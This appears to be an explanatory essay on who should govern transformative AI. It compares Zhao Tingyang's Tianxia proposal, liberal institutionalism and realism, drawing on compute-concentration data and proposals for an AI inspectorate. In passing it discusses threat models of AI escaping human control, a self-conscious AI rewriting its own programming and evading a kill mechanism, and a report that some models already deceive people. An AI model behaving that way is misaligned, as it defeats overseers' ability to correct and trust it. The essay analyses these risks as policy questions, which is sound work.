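# Whose world order should govern transformative AI: Tianxia, liberal institutions or the balance of power

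## What does it mean to ask whose world order should govern AI?

The governance of transformative AI, a subject in international relations and political philosophy, concerns the rules under which states and companies build and use such AI, and who makes those rules. Transformative AI means AI whose effects on the economy, science and military power would be at least as large as those of the industrial revolution. Because the definition depends only on effects, a system could qualify without resembling a human mind.

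AI has probably not had effects of that size yet, but it is improving fast. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures progress by how long a human expert would need for tasks at which a model succeeds 50% of the time. On METR's original plot, this length doubled every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), found that some capabilities are still growing exponentially and that the capabilities are getting harder to measure. Models lag behind on work that needs judgment. In one test they designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful.

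### The vocabulary

Some terms in this debate mean something different in the study of international relations than in everyday conversation. It helps to picture a private road with a dozen houses and no town council to look after it.

A world order is the lasting arrangement of who holds authority over whom in world politics, and by what rules. A residential street has something similar in its residents' shared understanding of who mends the potholes, who parks where and who settles quarrels. That understanding outlasts any particular quarrel and is already in place when new families move in.

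Sovereignty is final authority over a territory and the people in it, which outsiders ought to respect. Outsiders may object to what a state does within its territory, even when it affects them, but they may not intervene to stop it.

Anarchy means the absence of any authority above states, not chaos. No one has authority over the twelve households, but they still clear the snow together most winters because each wants to get its car out.

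Hierarchy is an arrangement in which some members hold accepted authority over others. For example, the households on a road might agree that the retired engineer at number 4 decides when it needs resurfacing, and pay for the work even in years when they would rather have waited. A burglar can also make a family hand over money, but he has power over them without authority, because the family does not think it owes him anything.

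Hegemony is the leadership of an order by one dominant power that largely sets its rules. Suppose one household on a street owns the only snowplough. It clears the whole road for free, and everyone else parks on the left so that the plough can get through, although nobody voted for that rule. The other households are still formally equal and could in principle buy their own plough, so hegemony and anarchy can coexist. Much of the argument about AI is over whether anyone other than the dominant power would in practice have the resources to develop comparable systems.

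### Why AI raises the question

Many harms from AI stay within one country. *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Tallberg, Erman and colleagues, 2023) describes how the Australian government had to cancel 400,000 welfare debts that an automated scheme had wrongly issued, and how a Dutch algorithm pushed tens of thousands of families into poverty over child benefits, after which the government resigned. National law could in principle have dealt with both cases, so neither requires a theory of world order.

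The case for rules above the state rests on other kinds of harm. Tallberg and colleagues give the example of autonomous weapons. A state with looser rules may gain an edge in developing them, which gives its rivals a reason to loosen their own, and all of them may end up with less regulation than any of them wanted. AI developers are also multinational firms, which can work across several jurisdictions at once, making them harder for any one state to regulate. Governments have accepted the general point, at least in public statements. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024) collects such statements from the United States and China, including the 2023 Bletchley Declaration, in which both countries and 27 other signatories called many AI risks "inherently international in nature". Experts in both countries also worried about AI escaping human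 control, a danger that would not be confined to the country where it began.

The other half of the problem is concentration. It is easiest to measure in computing power, or compute, because the leading models need huge numbers of specialised chips, and nearly all advanced AI chips pass through Taiwan for packaging and so appear in customs records. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, a tracker from a research institute that studies AI trends, estimated in October 2026 that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 had ended up in the United States, about 10% in China (including chips China makes itself), and the remaining 18% or so in all other countries combined.

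The American lead is growing. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the same research, put the American share of newly acquired compute at 78% for the first half of 2026. China's share is larger by number of chips, at about 18% of the world's total, but it relies more on weaker chips, partly because of export controls. These shares could still change quickly. World capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. At that pace, roughly 70% of all capacity is less than a year old at any time, so a country's share mostly reflects its recent purchases.

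The Chinese figures are somewhat uncertain. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents (a unit of compute based on an Nvidia chip) into China through 2025. The middle estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's total. Federal Reserve staff (2026), using Epoch AI's separate data on computing clusters, treat the Chinese numbers in that data as lower bounds because coverage is limited and China's computing infrastructure is opaque. Neither problem seems large enough to change the overall comparison. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts world capacity at 17.1 million H100-equivalents, so even the highest smuggling estimate is less than a tenth of it.

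If we count by owner instead of location, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Chip production is even more concentrated. Stanford HAI notes that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip. So "who has the compute" could mean two states, five firms or one chipmaker, depending on whether we look at location, ownership or chip production.

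Whoever leads in AI may end up setting rules for everyone else, and to some extent this has already happened. Officials in Washington use export controls to decide which American chips Chinese companies may lawfully buy. Epoch AI expects Huawei, the Chinese chipmaker, to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and thinks the share could be around 1% by 2028 if Huawei cannot get foreign memory chips. GZERO Media's *AI is global, but its powerhouses aren't* (2026) points out that people in nearly 150 countries use AI on infrastructure that the United States and China largely control. Most of those people live under governments with little say over how that infrastructure develops.

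### Three families of proposals

Proposals for an inclusive world order take the whole world as their basic unit and count nobody as an outsider. The best-known is Tianxia, "all under heaven", an ancient Chinese idea of the world as one political space that the philosopher Zhao Tingyang has renewed as a theory of world order. The idea is appealing for AI because a system in which each government answers only to its own citizens looks badly suited to preventing harms that can reach anyone. The worry is that somebody has to speak for the whole world, and people who dislike the decisions made on their behalf cannot move somewhere those decisions don't apply.

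Liberal institutionalists think that states can cooperate under anarchy, without a ruler above them, if institutions supply rules, information and monitoring. On the private road, such an institution might be a shared notebook that records who shovelled and when. Nobody commands the households, but most would not want their neighbours to see that they had skipped a turn. A common model for such institutions is the trade system, centred on the World Trade Organization. Liberals disagree about whom to admit. Some want bodies open to every state, while others favour a values gate, a membership rule that admits only states professing certain values, such as democracy or human rights.

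Realists expect much less from institutions. In their view, states under anarchy must look after their own power and security, so agreements last only while they suit the strong. Weaker states can arm themselves or form alliances to restrain the strongest, and the result is a balance of power. A realist would give more weight to the compute figures than to any declaration, and would probably conclude that the rules for AI will be whatever Washington and Beijing can both accept, perhaps negotiated directly between them. Someone can hold this view and regret it, since it is mainly a claim about how states behave and only secondarily advice about what to do.

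Real policies mix the three. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, with Teddy Tawil, 2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment, proposes that democracies build AI infrastructure together. That sounds like a liberal club, but the reason given is that this infrastructure will shape the global balance of power. Chinese policy is mixed too. In its 2023 initiative on AI governance, quoted by Wasil and Durgin, the government says that "no country should be left behind" and supports talks within the United Nations on a new international institution. But its national AI plan, as Tallberg and colleagues describe it, treats AI as a way to leapfrog rivals and make the country more competitive. China has since led the founding of its own institution, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), in Shanghai in July 2026.

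The arrangements governments had built by 2023 did not follow any of the three designs either. Tallberg and colleagues call them a regime complex, a set of partly overlapping bodies and rules with no clear centre. International organisations put in place 166 AI governance initiatives between 2015 and 2021, and national authorities put in place 154, but no single body had become the main global regulator.

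### Two meanings of "whose"

"Whose order?" can be a question about authority, meaning who makes the rules, who can enforce them, and who can refuse them. It can also be about ideas, meaning whose philosophy explains why anyone should obey. Tallberg and colleagues similarly distinguish empirical research, which maps and explains existing governance, from normative research, which asks whether that governance meets standards such as democracy and justice.

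The two questions can have different answers. China could lead an AI organisation that runs on ordinary treaties between sovereign states, so that the authority would be partly Chinese but the ideas mostly not. Or a group of countries could adopt Tianxia principles without giving Beijing a special role. Keeping the questions apart helps avoid two common mistakes. One is to conclude that an idea is false because a government stands to gain from it, though the gain is a good reason to look hard at how that government would use the idea. The other is to assume that an organisation with a generous philosophy will treat dissenting members well.

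### Three yardsticks

It is possible to compare the proposals on many grounds. Three matter most here.

Value pluralism is the view that there are several genuine human values or ways of life that can't be ranked on a single scale. Someone who must choose between a career abroad and living near ageing parents, for example, may feel that neither life is simply better. We can use this view to judge a world order by how much room it leaves for societies that have settled such questions differently. Even documents presented as technical safety texts can contain views about good politics. Wasil and Durgin quote a Chinese security standard for generative AI that lists violations of "core Socialist values" among the main risks, and the summary of a US Senate bill that directs officials to seek coalitions with "like-minded" countries on AI standards.

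The treatment of non-states covers companies, civil society, stateless and Indigenous peoples, and contested governments such as Taiwan's. Diplomats could perhaps leave most of them out of older arms control, but that is harder with AI because five companies own most of the compute and the key factories belong to a firm from Taiwan, which most governments do not recognise as a state. Having a voice is also separate from having power. An Indigenous community whose language and records end up in training data may not get a hearing under any order, whereas Amazon will get one under almost all of them.

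Universal coordination means that every actor able to cause a particular harm follows a common rule to prevent it. Which actors this includes depends on the harm. A limit on the largest training runs might need to bind only a handful of companies and their governments. A rule against misusing smaller models has to reach far more people, and their number is likely to grow as small models improve. Stanford HAI reports that OLMo 3.1 Think 32B matches Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters, the numbers adjusted during training.

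An order can do well on one of these yardsticks and badly on another, sometimes for the same reason. A club of democracies might agree on strict rules quickly and give civil society a real hearing because its members share values. However, requiring those values would exclude China and leave a leading developer unbound. A bargain between Washington and Beijing could cover about 82% of the compute added since 2022 without asking either side to change its values, but everyone else would have no part in drafting it. A world assembly that admitted every people and every way of life might do best on the first two yardsticks and still fail to agree on any binding rules.

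How much each failure matters depends on the danger one has in mind. If a single reckless developer could cause a catastrophe, a rule that binds nine developers out of ten may be worth little, and it could make sense to accept considerable unfairness to bind the tenth. If the main danger is slower, such as one society's assumptions spreading through the software that everyone uses, a rule that binds everyone could itself cause that harm.

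## What does the Tianxia proposal say, and how does it apply to AI?

Zhao Tingyang, a philosopher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, published his first book on Tianxia in 2005 and a fuller theory, *All under Heaven*, in 2016. Other Chinese thinkers have revived the idea, including Xu (2018) in *The New Tianxia*. Zhao's version is the best known, and he has applied it to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human.

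### The Zhou model

About 3,000 years ago, a small people called the Zhou overthrew the Shang, who had led an alliance of tribes in what is now China. Zhao (2009), in *A Political World Philosophy in terms of All-under-heaven (Tian-xia)*, puts the Zhou at fewer than 70,000 people, the Shang at more than a million, and the number of tribes in the region at about 1,000. The Zhou could not expect to rule by force for long. They had to win and keep the allegiance of states that might be stronger than they were, according to Zhao (2008) in *Debating China's Future*.

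According to Zhao, the Zhou managed this by offering the other tribes a system worth belonging to. A central government maintained common laws, settled disputes between the sub-states, and controlled shared resources such as rivers and minerals. The sub-states ran their own economies and kept their own customs and values. In return, they contributed to the common wealth and helped in disasters. They also needed the centre's recognition to be legitimate. People could move to any sub-state and work there, and any nation at peace with the members could join. The centre could lead a punitive expedition against a sub-state that broke the common law, but if the centre itself ruled unjustly, its subjects had a right to revolt.

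Zhao also says that the centre had six army divisions, against three for a large sub-state, two for a medium one and one for a small one. So the centre could probably beat any single sub-state, but two large ones together could match it, and a wider coalition could overthrow it. Zhao thinks this made a dominating superpower nearly impossible. It also limited what the centre could enforce, and he accepts that this ruined the system, because the centre could not cope with the ambitions of the stronger sub-states. In 221 BC the first Qin emperor, having annexed the other states, replaced what was left of the system with a centralised empire.

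It is unclear how well the arrangement worked even before then. Zhao credits it with centuries of peace. In a review of *All under Heaven*, the historian Peter Zarrow (2025) points out that by the book's own account the system was in decline for the last 500 of its 800 years, and he asks whether Zhao prettifies Chinese history. In *Rethinking Empire from a Chinese Concept 'All-under-Heaven' (Tian-xia,天下)*, Zhao (2006) calls Tianxia a conceptual empire that "has never really existed", but in the 2009 article he says the Zhou did put it into practice. Both can be true if the Zhou only came close to the ideal, but then their history is weak evidence that the ideal would work.

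In a Russian-language interview, *Система «Тянься» для будущего мира и мира в будущем*, Zhao (2024) says that his theory removes the hierarchy and the single ruler from the ancient idea of Tianxia, leaving a network without a centre. Some critics still find it hierarchical.

### Starting from the world

The main idea Zhao takes from the Zhou is to start with the world. He treats it as the highest political unit, with states under it and families under states. Western political theory, he says, starts with individuals and builds up to nation-states, so that world politics is whatever happens between those states. On this view, even the United Nations is mostly a place where national interests meet.

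For Zhao, a "world" consists of the land, the "hearts" of all peoples (roughly, their general consent), and a political institution that serves them all. An emperor who conquered every country would hold the land but lack the peoples' consent, so he would not really have Tianxia. Zhao calls the present world a "non-world" because humanity currently has neither a world institution nor general agreement on one.

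Zhao's main argument for starting there is that no state can make itself secure alone. He quotes Lu Buwei, a minister of the third century BC, who held that states are unsafe in a disordered world, just as families are in a disordered state. This seems too strong as a general claim, because some countries have stayed peaceful through long wars nearby. It is more convincing for harms that borders do not stop, such as those from AI, so AI is a better case for Zhao's theory than many older problems in world politics.

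An official deciding whether to allow a sale of advanced chips would normally ask whether it makes her own country richer or safer. On Zhao's approach, she would have to ask whether the resulting distribution of chips is good for the world, including the country that wants to buy them. She might still refuse the sale, but she would need a reason beyond the buyer being a rival.

She would also need a way to know what the world's peoples want. In the 2006 article, Zhao does not trust elections to show this, because money, the media and strategic voting distort them. He prefers careful observation of social trends, above all of whether people freely choose to follow a government. He also describes, with apparent sympathy, a traditional Chinese view that most people do not know what is best for them and that an elite should decide for them. But people who obey out of fear can look much like people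 who obey out of conviction, and an elite that wants to stay in power has a reason not to distinguish them.

### The main concepts

The principle of no outside (*wuwai*) means that the political world includes everyone, so no people is foreign or an enemy by nature. Zhao illustrates it with an old story about a man from the state of Jing who lost his bow and did not look for it, since another man of Jing would find it. Confucius thought he should have left out "of Jing" and said only that one man had lost a bow and another had found it. In AI governance, the principle would count against admitting only countries that hold certain values. It would not protect a member that breaks the rules, since the Zhou sent punitive expeditions against such members.

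Because Tianxia would include everyone, people who disagree deeply would have to live under one system. Zhao's answer is compatibility. He told the sociologist Sari Hanafi (2024), in *Tianxia System and Smart Democracy*, that he prefers this word to "harmony", the more popular translation, and he compares it with Leibniz's idea of compossibility, the ability of different things to exist together in one world. Two religions can be compatible in this sense while each thinks the other mistaken. This is why Zhao calls Tianxia a system and not a community, which in his view would need shared beliefs. He also imagines a new encyclopedia, supported by the internet and AI, that would treat the knowledge of all civilisations with equal respect. Compatibility requires less than agreement, but a movement whose members feel obliged to conquer everyone else still could not join without changing, and somebody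 would have to judge which movements are like that.

Relational rationality is Zhao's rule that reducing mutual hostility comes before maximising one's own gain. He supports it in *Can This Ancient Chinese Philosophy Save Us from Global Chaos?* with a thought experiment called the imitation test. Every player starts out selfish, with no authority above them, and copies whatever works for the others. If one player does well by stealing from his neighbours, they notice and begin to steal too, and he soon loses as much as he takes. If he does well by cooperating, they can copy him without harming him. Zhao concludes that once everyone has learned every successful strategy, only those that put coexistence first still work.

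The test depends heavily on others being able to copy the strategy. A thief nobody can imitate does not face this problem, and a player who wins outright in the first round has nobody left to retaliate. Zarrow reports that Zhao expects technological progress to become impossible to monopolise. Compute does not look impossible to monopolise so far, given the size of the American lead. A government that expected a large and permanent lead in AI could accept all of Zhao's reasoning and still decide that hostility is in its interest. The test is more persuasive for a government that expects its rivals to catch up within a few years.

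Zhao would let states keep national sovereignty but limit it by world sovereignty, which is authority over matters that affect all of humanity. Similarly, the owner of a flat can choose her own furniture but may not reroute the building's gas pipe, even where it runs through her kitchen. Some AI cases are easy to classify this way. A city's choice of software for school timetables seems to fall under national sovereignty, and a system that could help someone start a pandemic seems to fall under world sovereignty. Many cases are harder, because a model trained for domestic use can have effects anywhere once somebody copies it. Whoever decides which matters affect all of humanity could therefore end up with most of the power.

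Zhao has also rewritten the Golden Rule. In its traditional negative form, it forbids us to do to others what we would not want them to do to us. Zhao objects that this makes each person the judge of what is good for everyone else. A manager who would not mind being bluntly criticized in front of the whole office could use the traditional rule to defend treating a shy colleague that way, even if it humiliated her. Under Zhao's version, we should not do to others what *they* would not want us to do to them, so the manager would have to go by what the colleague wants.

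Taken literally, however, this gives everyone a veto. A burglar could object to being arrested, and an AI company might object to inspectors in its data centres. Zhao presumably does not mean to protect either, since he wants a world authority that limits dangerous technology. He needs to explain which objections count, in terms that people from very different societies could accept.

### Confucian improvement

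Economists call a change a Pareto improvement if it makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off. Zhao thinks this standard is too weak. In a Confucian improvement, one party gains only if all the others gain too. *Tianxia*, an essay by Zhao with a reply by the French philosopher Régis Debray, traces the idea to Confucius, who held that a person improves only by letting others improve.

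Suppose three countries start with a wellbeing of 5 each, which we can write as (5, 5, 5). The table compares four possible changes.

| New position | Pareto improvement? | Confucian improvement? |
|---|---|---|
| (9, 5, 5) | Yes | No |
| (6, 6, 6) | Yes | Yes |
| (100, 6, 6) | Yes | Yes |
| (4, 6, 6) | No | No |

The move to (9, 5, 5) might represent a country that builds a powerful AI system and keeps all the benefits. Nobody is worse off, so it is a Pareto improvement, but it fails Zhao's test because two countries gain nothing. If wellbeing were transferable, the first country could give one unit to each of the others. The result, (7, 6, 6), has the same total of 19 and passes the test.

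It could also share much less. A result of (8.98, 5.01, 5.01) has the same total and also passes, because the rule sets no minimum gain for any country and no maximum gap between countries. At (100, 6, 6) everyone has gained, but the gap has grown from zero to 94. The condition therefore holds even if AI makes one country enormously rich and the rest only slightly richer. The rule blocks exclusive gains but doesn't require equality. It can even protect an unequal starting point. A move from (100, 6, 6) to (90, 20, 20) would fail because the richest country loses.

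Zhao could reply that relational rationality comes first, and that a gap of 94 would create hostility. That may well be right, but then the objection to the gap comes from relational rationality, and the improvement rule adds little. Applying the improvement rule to each decision would also bring the world to a standstill, because hardly any single act benefits everyone on Earth. In his essay with Debray, Zhao writes of institutional arrangements that let everyone improve simultaneously. This suggests a more workable reading, in which the rule applies to a whole system of rules over time, and a country that loses from one can gain from others.

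### Smart democracy

Zhao's most detailed institutional proposal is about voting. In the interview with Hanafi, he says that people with political, financial and media power have learned to remake public opinion by selling illusions, and that the result looks so much like democracy that democracy cannot defend itself against it. His alternative, "smart democracy", has two stages.

In the first stage each person has two votes, one for and one against. The candidate with the highest net score (votes for minus votes against) wins, and ties go to the candidate with more votes in favour. In Zhao's example, candidate A has 51% in favour and 31% against, for a net score of 20. Candidate B has 41% in favour and 11% against, for a net score of 30, and wins. A would have won an ordinary majority vote, but nearly a third of the voters dislike A, and Zhao thinks dislike matters even more than liking.

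This could be a sensible way to choose between AI policies when one of them frightens a large minority. But a third candidate with 31% in favour and nobody against would score 31 and beat both A and B, perhaps only because most voters had never heard of her. Voters can also use their negative votes strategically. If another 11% of the electorate voted against B just to help A, B's score would fall to 19 and A would win.

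In the second stage, experts vote on what the public has chosen and can block it. Zhao describes this as a separation of powers in which the people decide what is desirable and a scientific committee decides what is feasible. According to Zarrow, the version in *All under Heaven* has two committees with vetoes, one from the natural sciences and one from the humanities. Zhao told Hanafi that the whole scheme is about 50% modern democracy, 30% the ancient sage Jizi's method for making public decisions, and 20% Plato's philosopher king.

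Hanafi asks who would nominate the experts, given that they often divide along political lines. Zhao concedes that there is no perfect solution. He would rely on reputation, for instance by choosing leading scientists who have won important prizes, and he thinks there are ways to cut off secret financial links. In AI, many of these links are public, because leading researchers often work for the companies that a committee would have to judge.

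A harder problem is that questions about AI rarely divide into what is desirable and what is feasible. Suppose voters approve a system that would speed up medical research but has a one in a thousand chance of causing a serious accident. Scientists can try to estimate that chance, but whether the research is worth the risk is a question about values. If the committee blocks the system because it judges the risk too high to accept, it has overruled the voters on the part of the decision that was supposed to be theirs. Smart democracy at least gives people a formal vote, an advance on the 2006 article, in which the elite only had to observe them.

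### From superintelligence to a world authority

Zhao began writing about AI risk some years before the current systems appeared. In 2018, Jeffrey Ding's *The Bostrom of China?* introduced English-speaking readers to a long essay by Zhao, whom Ding compared with Nick Bostrom, the philosopher known for his work on superintelligence. The essay covers four near-term worries: a paradox about self-driving cars, unemployment, people's growing alienation from one another, and AI weapons. Zhao does not expect mass unemployment to last. He worries more that if machines meet all our needs, we will no longer need other people and life will lose much of its meaning.

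National laws could deal with most of these problems, AI weapons being the exception. The main case for Tianxia comes from the distant worry, superintelligence, which Zhao developed further in a 2022 book, *The Myth or Elegy of Artificial Intelligence*. His argument has roughly four premises:

1. An AI that became conscious of itself could rewrite its own rules and threaten human existence.
2. No technical safeguard would be certain to contain it.
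3. The states and companies able to build it will not restrain themselves.
4. Only a world authority could restrain them.

It follows that we need a world authority, which for Zhao means a Tianxia system.

Zhao's emphasis on consciousness is distinctive. He writes in *How Could AI Develop Its Self-consciousness?* that the danger will come from self-consciousness, not capacity. Xuejian Zhou explains the reasoning in a review of *The Myth or Elegy of Artificial Intelligence*. Current AI follows rules that it cannot reflect on and has trouble with self-reference and infinity. An AI able to reflect on its own system could change its programs to suit its needs, and if it invented a universal language, it could reinterpret every other program too.

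This seems to be the weakest part of the argument. Trouble with infinity is a poor sign of safety, because a proof about infinitely many numbers is still a finite text that a machine can write and check. More importantly, an AI system can be dangerous without being conscious. At a Tsinghua University forum, the computer scientist and Turing Award winner Yao Qizhi warned that AI breakthroughs in biology could help people create "mirror life", a hypothetical synthetic organism that might cause a deadly disaster, and that some models can already deceive people (Li 2025, reporting for China Youth Daily). Neither danger requires the AI to be conscious of itself. Little else in Zhao's argument requires this either, so he could replace "conscious of itself" with "very capable and hard to control" and keep the other premises.

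As safeguards, Zhao suggests almost unlimited energy, so that humans and AI need not compete for it, and a mechanism that destroys an AI if it tries to modify its own programming. He does not think such a mechanism could be foolproof, because an AI intelligent enough to be dangerous might find a way around it. If people had come to depend on that AI, destroying it would also be a disaster. In his view, the only complete protection is not to build an all-powerful AI that can reflect on itself. He was no more optimistic in his endorsement of a new book on superintelligence, which Fudan University (2026) posted in June. He wrote that all the available strategies have shortcomings "and may prove ineffective".

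A ban would have to bind everyone able to build such a system, and Zhao does not expect them to hold back voluntarily. They face the same pressure from rivals as states developing autonomous weapons, and he has little faith in moral appeals to people who stand to gain money or power. This may be too pessimistic, since governments sometimes accept limits when their rivals accept the same ones. They would still need a way to check that their rivals were complying.

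According to Xuejian Zhou, Zhao holds that only a Tianxia system can manage the world's technological risks. The other premises support only a common rule for everyone who could build the dangerous system. A treaty with inspections might be enough for a handful of companies. Controlling thousands of groups might take a much stronger authority, but even that could be a world federation founded on individual rights. Zhao could argue that more countries would join a system that doesn't require them to share values. This would be a reason to prefer Tianxia, but it would not make Tianxia the only option.

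The ban is also in some tension with Confucian improvement. In the last row of the table, a move from (5, 5, 5) to (4, 6, 6) fails. A limit on superintelligence could look the same to the leading country, which would give up profits and power while the others became safer. If the leader believed it was in serious danger too, it would count its own survival as a gain, and the limit would pass. So the test works well when everyone agrees about the risk. When the leading developer thinks the risk is small, which is when outsiders would most want a limit, it can object that it is being asked to accept a loss. The world authority would then have to compensate it or overrule its estimate of the danger.

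### The warning against human values

Zhao also disagrees with many AI researchers about alignment, the usual goal of making an AI's aims and behaviour fit human values, preferences and intentions. Li reports that Zhao opened at the Tsinghua forum in June 2025 by asking whether AI needs to align with humans at all. Zhao said that humans have done all the bad things on Earth, while other creatures have done nothing bad beyond their biological needs. In his view, AI should be safe as long as people do not incite it to crime, but an AI aligned with human values could well become dangerous by imitating humans.

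He thought a code of AI ethics would not help either, because people often forget their own ethics when they see a profit, and a code that cannot bind humans is unlikely to bind AI. The important question for him was whether humans would keep the ability to control AI. He believed they still had it, since they understood both themselves and the machines, but that they would lose this advantage once AI far exceeded them.

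Zhao is right that human behaviour is a bad model for a powerful machine. But most people's ideals are better than their behaviour, and those who want to align AI with human values usually mean the ideals. A person who lies fairly often can still want an honest assistant. Language models also learn from huge amounts of human writing before anyone tries to align them, and that writing contains our cruelty and greed, so skipping alignment would not keep them out of the model. And an AI with no values of its own would still do what its owner wanted, which brings back the human selfishness that Zhao was trying to avoid.

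The other speakers drew different conclusions. Yao called for urgent work on alignment and ways of evaluating it, and for AI that developers could mathematically prove safe. Zeng Yi, who directs a centre for AI ethics and governance at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, agreed that aligning AI to humans alone was wrong. But he hoped that people and superintelligent AI would build a shared society, and that human values would evolve in the process.

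Zhao is sometimes closer to Zeng than his warnings suggest. He told Hanafi that "super AI" might one day work with human minds in smart democracy and make it less ideological. This hope is hard to reconcile with a ban on superintelligence unless AI can become extremely capable without becoming a self, which his distinction between capacity and consciousness allows. If that distinction fails, he probably has to give up either the hope or the ban.

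### No route and no design

Zarrow complains that Zhao says almost nothing about how to reach a Tianxia system and little about what it would look like. Zarrow finds two hints of a route in the book. People might change the way they think, or globalisation and technology might gradually wear down the advantages of the dominant states. But he notes that Zhao spends more space on how the same forces could produce a world autocracy.

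In his reply to Zhao, Debray asks what language the global constitution would be written in, which supreme court would enforce it, who would nominate the judges, and where the capital would be. He suspects that the answers would favour whichever power created the system, because "there can be no unity without a unifying, dominating force."

Zhao's general answer is that he is doing philosophy, not strategy. In the 2024 interview he says that Tianxia belongs to the future, because the conditions for it do not exist yet. It would need advances in AI, new energy sources such as controlled fusion, a common currency, a world tax rate, and major changes in the political systems of individual countries. He describes Tianxia as a method for looking at the world's problems, one that offers some hope of less suffering but does not guarantee happiness. He denies that it is a utopia, but Zarrow says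 he does not know what else to call an ideal scheme for the future.

This seems a fair defence of the philosophy. A theory of justice does not need a timetable, and people can already use Tianxia to judge existing institutions, for example by asking whether a proposed AI agreement leaves some country with nothing. But Zhao also offers Tianxia as the only way to manage the risk from superintelligence, and a system that has to wait for better AI, fusion power and a world currency could easily arrive after superintelligence does.

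The missing design also matters because the centre's strength affects both whether it could restrain a large state and whether the sub-states could restrain it. When Debray worries about a Chinese-led order replacing an American one, Zhao replies that under Tianxia "the system itself is king". He compares it to Switzerland, where the centre mostly coordinates and some citizens cannot name the president. But Switzerland has federal laws and an army, and its modern constitution followed a civil war in 1847, which is closer to Debray's picture of how federations begin. A centre as modest as the one Zhao describes would probably not frighten anyone, but it is hard to see how it could make a large state shut down a superintelligence project. The Zhou had the same problem enforcing their authority with six divisions against three. A centre with sixty might be able to do so, but the sub-states would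 then lose the threat of revolt that was supposed to restrain it.

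## What do liberal institutionalists propose?

The Zhou centre needed enough soldiers to discipline a large state, but not enough to dominate all the states. Liberal institutionalists avoid this problem by proposing an order with no central commander. States write the rules, monitor one another and punish violators themselves. The institution only has to make this easy and reliable enough to be worth doing.

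### How institutions make cooperation pay

In *After Hegemony* (1984), Robert Keohane accepts the realist premise that states are selfish and act under anarchy. He argues that such states can still have good reasons to work together, and he borrows an example from the economist Ronald Coase to show what hinders cooperation.

Soot from a paint factory dirties the washing at a laundry. The laundry could dry its clothes indoors for $20,000, or the factory could stop the soot for $10,000. Even if the factory has every right to pollute, the laundry can pay it $15,000 to stop, which leaves each of them $5,000 better off. By Coase's logic, a country endangered by its neighbour's AI could likewise pay the neighbour to be more careful. But Coase assumed a working legal system, perfect information and free bargaining, and world politics has none of these. Keohane thinks institutions can partly make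 up for their absence.

International institutions make bargaining easier, because governments that already have a meeting place and agreed procedures do not have to start over with each problem. Governments can also more easily trade a concession on one issue for one on another, such as chip sales for inspections.

Institutions also supply information. A used-car buyer cannot easily tell a good car from a bad one, so she offers less, and owners of good cars don't sell. Secretive governments have a similar problem, because other governments discount their promises even when they are sincere. Keohane therefore sees an advantage in open government, even though leaks and public quarrels can make it look unreliable.

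Finally, institutions make reputation matter. A government may refuse its manufacturers' request for an illegal quota on foreign nuts and bolts because it hopes to sell semiconductors abroad. Keohane gives reputation more weight than formal punishment, which also harms the punisher. When he wrote, members of the trade regime had used its provisions for retaliation only once, without much effect.

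The prisoner's dilemma, a model that Keohane relies on, shows why information matters so much. Suppose two countries, A and B, choose each year whether to restrain their AI projects or race. The numbers below are invented, and A's result comes first.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

In a single year, each country does better by racing, whatever the other does. So both race and get 1 each, when mutual restraint would have given them 3 each. But if the game goes on indefinitely, B can respond to cheating by racing in every later year. If each country values next year's result at a fraction *d* of this year's, permanent restraint is worth 3/(1 − *d*) and cheating is worth 4 + *d*/(1 − *d*), so cheating gains nothing if *d* is at least 1/3. If B takes two years to notice, A gets 4 twice, and *d* has to be at least 0.58.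 Faster detection can therefore sustain an agreement between governments that would otherwise be too impatient to keep it.

### Why the strongest state might tie its own hands

In *After Victory* (2001), John Ikenberry suggests why a country that can get its way without rules might still accept them. A state that has just won a major war is probably stronger than it will be later. Weaker states will resist it if it uses its power freely, but they have less to fear from its leadership if it binds itself by rules and gives them a say. Those rules may also go on protecting its interests after its power has faded.

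Ikenberry's main example is the United States after 1945. Ruggie (1995) likewise argues that American policymakers had institutional aims of their own in the United Nations, NATO and European unification, and pursued them against realist opposition. But the bargain also involved pressure. Keohane describes how the United States controlled the level of Britain's financial reserves and strengthened its hold on Middle Eastern oil, which made it harder for Britain to resist American plans.

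The United States could make a similar offer on AI, since it has most of the world's compute. But Ikenberry's argument applies best to a leader that expects to decline. The American share of new compute has been rising, and a government that thinks AI will make its lead permanent has little reason to guard against losing it.

### An inspectorate for AI

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sends inspectors to check that countries are not diverting civilian nuclear material to weapons. In 2023, OpenAI's leaders suggested that superintelligence would eventually need a similar agency. Governments would declare their large data centres, and inspectors would check the declarations against chip sales and visit the sites. The inspectors would also test the most capable models, or audit the developers' own tests, and report violations to a political body that could impose penalties.

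An outside inspector is easier to believe than a party that inspects itself. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) quotes Hans Blix, a former head of the IAEA, who compared the agency's work to lift inspection. He said that a sign would be less credible if it said the building's owner had inspected the lift himself.

But AI inspectors would probably need to see much more than nuclear inspectors do. Judging whether a model is safe may require access to algorithms and training methods, which an inspector could memorise and take home. Trager and colleagues note that some states are believed to have used the IAEA to learn technical secrets, and the leading AI companies would have a lot to lose.

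The politics are also harder. The permanent members of the UN Security Council all have nuclear weapons and want to stop other countries from getting them, so they agree on the purpose of inspection. With AI, the most important places to inspect would be in the United States and China. The IAEA refers violations to the Security Council. An AI agency that did the same could expose a violation by either country, but that country could veto any punishment. No such agency exists as of late 2026.

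### Certifying countries instead of companies

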